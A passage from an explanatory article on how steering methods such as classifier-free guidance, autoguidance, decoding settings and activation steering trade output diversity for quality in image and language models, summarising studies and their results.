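| 2 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 3 | 15.93 | 377 |
| 5 | 21.53 | 421 |

A little guidance improved both the Inception Score and FID, which measures how far a set of images as a whole is from real photographs. Above a scale of 1.3, the Inception Score kept rising but FID got worse, and at a scale of 2 FID was slightly worse than without guidance. The useful range was narrower for images of 64 by 64 pixels, where a scale of 1.1 improved FID from 1.80 to 1.55 but a scale of 1.2 made it worse than without guidance.

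Lost variety is probably not the only reason FID rose, because Ho and Salimans noticed that strongly guided pictures also had saturated colours. Recall is a more specific measure of variety. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) measured it for classifier guidance, an older method that uses a separate image classifier to push pictures towards a class. Stronger guidance steadily lowered recall as it raised precision. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) reports that recall and the Vendi score also fell for CFG with Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the guidance scale rose from 3.5 to 7.5.

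Guidance reduces variety in a systematic way. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) works out exactly what CFG does in a simplified model, where pictures for one prompt form several clusters and pictures without a prompt form a single broad cloud. In this model, guidance exaggerates the features of each cluster and also pulls outputs towards the one picture that the sampler would make if it started from zeros instead of random noise. The pull has a limit, so some variety remains however strong the guidance.

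Pfrommer and colleagues tested this on FLUX-Klein-9B with prompts whose unsteered pictures split almost evenly between two types, such as an animal facing left or right, or a flower in one of two colours. They generated pictures from the same 512 random starts at each guidance scale. Starting from actual zeros often produced a badly distorted image, so they approximated the zero-noise picture instead. The type shown in that approximation became more common as guidance increased, though the other type still appeared.

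The guidance scale that gives the most variety can be far from the one people prefer when they judge single pictures. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Backour and colleagues found the highest recall with no guidance, on one standard set of features, and the best FID at a scale of 1.6. They also showed 41 people pairs of pictures made from the same caption and the same starting noise. Across 1,458 votes, the raters preferred a scale of 4.14 to 1.6 by a margin that corresponds to winning about 73 per cent of comparisons. Their preference may have been sound, since precision and the match between picture and caption were also better at 4.14. But they saw only one picture per setting, so a loss of variety could not have affected their votes.

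### Guidance in the middle steps only

If guidance does most of its good and most of its harm at different steps, applying it only at the helpful steps should recover some of the lost variety. *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) tested this by applying CFG only during a continuous run of steps in the middle. With EDM2-XXL, a large ImageNet generator, the best FID with guidance at every step was 1.81. Guidance at only 6 of the 32 steps, at a higher scale, lowered it to 1.40. Most of the improvement was in recall, and precision changed little.

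Guidance harms diversity in the early steps because those steps settle the overall composition. The picture is still almost pure noise, and strong guidance pushes it towards what Kynkäänniemi and colleagues call a handful of "template images" for each prompt. In their simplified example, which uses single numbers instead of pictures, the prompt allows two clusters of values, but CFG at a scale of 6 produces almost none from one of them. Both clusters return when the early steps are unguided. The example uses exact predictions instead of a trained network, so the loss comes from CFG itself and not from poor training.

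Guidance in the last steps made little difference to FID, so leaving it out mainly saves computation. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) suggests that strong late guidance still reduces variety in fine details. In one example, pictures of a futuristic city made with extra guidance near the end contained almost identical flying cars, while those made with constant guidance had cars of different shapes in different places.

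Limiting guidance to the middle steps doesn't remove the trade-off between variety and quality. In Backour and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it raised recall from 0.46 to 0.51 compared with constant guidance at the same scale, but lowered precision from 0.69 to 0.63. The human raters scored it 4.14, slightly below constant guidance, though the difference could be due to chance.

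### Guiding a model with a worse version of itself

*Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that steering can raise quality without the usual loss of variety. Its method, autoguidance, uses the same formula as CFG but pushes away from the prediction of a smaller, less trained version of the model, given the same prompt, instead of the model's own prediction without the prompt. For the small generator EDM2-S, the guiding model was even smaller and received a sixteenth of the training, which added only 3.6 per cent to the training compute.

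The table compares the methods on ImageNet pictures of 512 by 512 pixels. FD-DINOv2 is calculated like FID but uses features from a newer network. The researchers searched for the best settings separately for each method and metric.

| Method | EDM2-S: FID | EDM2-S: FD-DINOv2 | EDM2-XXL: FID | EDM2-XXL: FD-DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 2.56 | 68.6 | 1.91 | 42.8 |
| CFG | 2.23 | 52.3 | 1.81 | 33.1 |
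| CFG in the middle steps only | 1.68 | 46.3 | 1.40 | 29.2 |
| Autoguidance | 1.34 | 36.7 | 1.25 | 24.2 |

On both metrics, the steered small model came closer to real photographs than the unsteered large one, which has more than five times as many weights.

Training leaves language models with some probability on junk, and Karras and colleagues start from the same weakness in image models. An image model with limited capacity spreads some probability over pictures that look wrong, and a weaker model spreads it more widely. The ratio of the stronger model's probability to the weaker model's is therefore highest where real pictures are, so pushing a bad sample towards a higher ratio moves it back towards them. Where the two models agree, the push is close to zero and barely changes the picture.

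CFG also has this effect, because the prediction without the prompt is the worse one. It has to cover every class at once and usually gets only a small share of the training. But because it lacks the prompt, pushing away from it also favours the most recognisable examples of the class. In Karras and colleagues' two-dimensional toy data, CFG and autoguidance both removed the stray points, but CFG also dropped entire branches of the class that autoguidance kept.

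A control experiment supports the idea that the two models must share their faults. Karras and colleagues deliberately damaged EDM2-S by randomly switching off 5 per cent of its internal signals, which worsened its FID from 2.56 to 4.98. Guiding it with a copy that had 10 per cent switched off brought FID back to 2.55. Guidance also worked when they added different amounts of noise to the two models' inputs. When one model had signals switched off and the other had a noisy input, guidance didn't help at any strength.

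Autoguidance also improved EDM2-S's FID from 11.67 to 3.86 when the model generated images without being given a class. This gain, at least, can't come from following the prompt more closely, because there was no prompt.

Backour and colleagues found further evidence that CFG mixes the two effects by measuring the gap between a small ImageNet model's predictions with and without the class label. In the early, noisy steps, the gap was about fifteen times the model's own error and was almost entirely information about the label, and guidance made FID worse. In later steps, the gap was smaller than the model's error, and guidance improved FID by 4 to 10 per cent. CFG therefore seems to help mainly in the steps where it most resembles autoguidance, which would explain why limiting it to the middle steps works.

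Backour and colleagues, who reject the idea that guidance cancels errors, argue that any guidance, including autoguidance, should eventually reduce variety because a trained pair of models always makes nearly the same errors on noisy pictures that are nearly the same. Guidance amplifies these errors, so it sends neighbouring pictures to the same place instead of letting them spread out. In toy data with ten clusters, increasing the guidance scale with a stronger and a weaker model concentrated the samples in fewer clusters.

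*Sampling 3D Molecular Conformers with Diffusion Transformers* (2025) applied autoguidance to the three-dimensional shapes of molecules and found that stronger guidance improved precision but could lower recall, a sign that it can reduce variety. Karras and colleagues did not measure precision or recall, and mention both as future work. They argue that autoguidance preserves variety because it lowered FID and because, in sample pictures, it kept a wider range of compositions, while CFG turned an unusual palace into an idealised one. The lower FID could also come from a gain in realism that outweighed a smaller loss of variety.

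Papers on other methods report better quality and variety together, but usually in comparison with other steered outputs. *Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) reports that a nonlinear form of CFG has better FID and recall than the standard form on several models. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) reports the highest accuracy and recall of three guidance methods on small images. Neither result shows that the steered images were as varied as unsteered ones.

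### Comparing text methods along a curve

Almost every decoding method has a setting that trades quality for diversity, such as the temperature or the nucleus threshold. Comparing two methods at one setting each can therefore be misleading. Suppose method A scores 7 for quality and 4 for diversity, while method B scores 6 for both. Neither is better overall. If lowering B's temperature raises its quality to 7 and reduces its diversity to 5, B is better, because it matches A's quality with more diversity. If its diversity falls to 4 instead, the two methods differ only in the settings their developers chose.

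A fair comparison runs each method at many settings and plots quality against diversity. Zhang and colleagues, who described the likelihood trap, compared several decoding methods this way. The methods performed about equally at settings that favoured diversity, and nucleus sampling performed best at settings that favoured quality. Most of the studies of contrastive decoding and activation steering described earlier report no such curve, so some of their gains may only reflect a trade of diversity for quality that a lower temperature would also have produced. Greedy decoding is the low-diversity end of the curve, and it matched or beat contrastive decoding in several image-reading models.

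Judge models tend to give predictable text higher scores, which can make a method that narrows a model's outputs look even better. Removing unusual outputs then raises the score both by eliminating failures and by leaving more predictable text. Comparing methods at equal diversity removes much of this advantage, because no method can then raise its score by narrowing the outputs more than the others do.

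### Reinforcement learning as a parallel case

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, so it isn't steering, but it may have a similar effect to sharpening. Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models trained this way with their base models to examine whether the training adds reasoning ability. According to Talwar and colleagues, the training raised accuracy but reduced diversity, which showed up in pass@k. Karan and Du found the same pattern on MATH500, where the trained model did better than the base model when each had one attempt at a problem, but not when each had many.

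Other results that Talwar et al. cite fit this account. He et al. (2025) found that GRPO training mainly raises the probability of answers that the base model already ranks highly. Another team got most of the usual benefit from training on a single example. One example is far too little to teach a model much mathematics, but it could be enough to change which of its existing behaviors the model uses.

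Lucky guesses can inflate the base model's pass@k even outside multiple-choice tests. On a problem with a short numerical answer, a model that guesses right once in a hundred attempts has a pass@256 of 0.92, so a base model with more varied guesses could outscore a trained model without producing a single sound solution. Checking the working as well as the final answer would show how often this happens. Lucky guesses matter less for programming tasks, where they rarely pass a full set of tests.

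Sharpening does not always reduce variety, since mild sharpening raised pass@k at large k in Talwar and colleagues' experiments. The loss of variety in reinforcement learning may therefore come from how far or how unevenly the training sharpens the model, rather than from sharpening itself.

### Steered text as training data

Developers who train a classifier to detect bad answers need many different examples of them. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) tested whether activation steering can supply these examples. They steered two open models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, towards four faults: claims that a source text doesn't support, toxicity, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They computed the steering vector in four ways.

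Stronger steering made the answers more alike. Deshpande and colleagues measured diversity across answers by how well the whole set compressed, and it fell with steering strength in seven of the eight combinations of model and fault. The variety of words within each answer changed less.

They then replaced the bad examples in existing training sets with steered answers from the smaller model, and trained classifiers on the result. For three of the four faults, the best steered data gave a better classifier than data from prompting. This comparison favours steering, because it compares the best of 28 or more steered settings with a single prompting run. Only 41 of the 136 steered settings beat prompting, of which 31 were for unsupported claims and none were for toxicity.

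Training data from steering settings that expressed the fault more strongly tended to produce worse classifiers, and moderate steering gave the best results. Deshpande and colleagues looked for a score that could predict which settings would work. The usual score, which combines how strongly the answers show the fault with how coherent they are, had a correlation with classifier performance of 0.38 for sycophancy and −0.05 for unsupported claims. Adding a measure of diversity raised the correlations to 0.43 and 0.27.

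This is modest evidence that diversity matters. With 28 settings per fault, a correlation of 0.27 could easily be due to chance. Strong steering also reduced coherence and changed answer length, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of diversity. A direct test would compare a varied training set with a repetitive one whose examples are equally strong and coherent.

### When narrowing matters

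Narrowing the range of outputs does no harm when a question has one correct answer and the model already tends to give it. If a model gets a sum right in 60 per cent of its samples, a method that always gives the model's most common answer is right every time. But if the most common answer is wrong, the same method removes the correct answers that used to appear occasionally. A user who can't check the answers may still prefer this method, as long as the model's most common answers are right often enough.

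The loss of diversity from steering matters when a person or program can choose among several outputs. If a program tests every attempt, one success is enough, so an unsteered model's occasional good ideas are useful. Similarly, a writer who asks for twenty plots to choose from gets little from twenty versions of the same one.

Variety can also matter across many users who each see a single output. If a prompt for a picture of a nurse produces a woman 70 per cent of the time without guidance and 95 per cent with it, each picture may look fine, but the share of men has fallen from 30 per cent to 5. When Ho and Salimans introduced CFG, they warned that lower diversity could do harm where some groups are already underrepresented in the data.

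Diversity is easier to recover after steering than after training, because steering leaves the weights unchanged. A user who needs more variety can reduce the guidance scale or raise the temperature. With only a model narrowed by training, the user may have to draw many more samples to find the base model's range.
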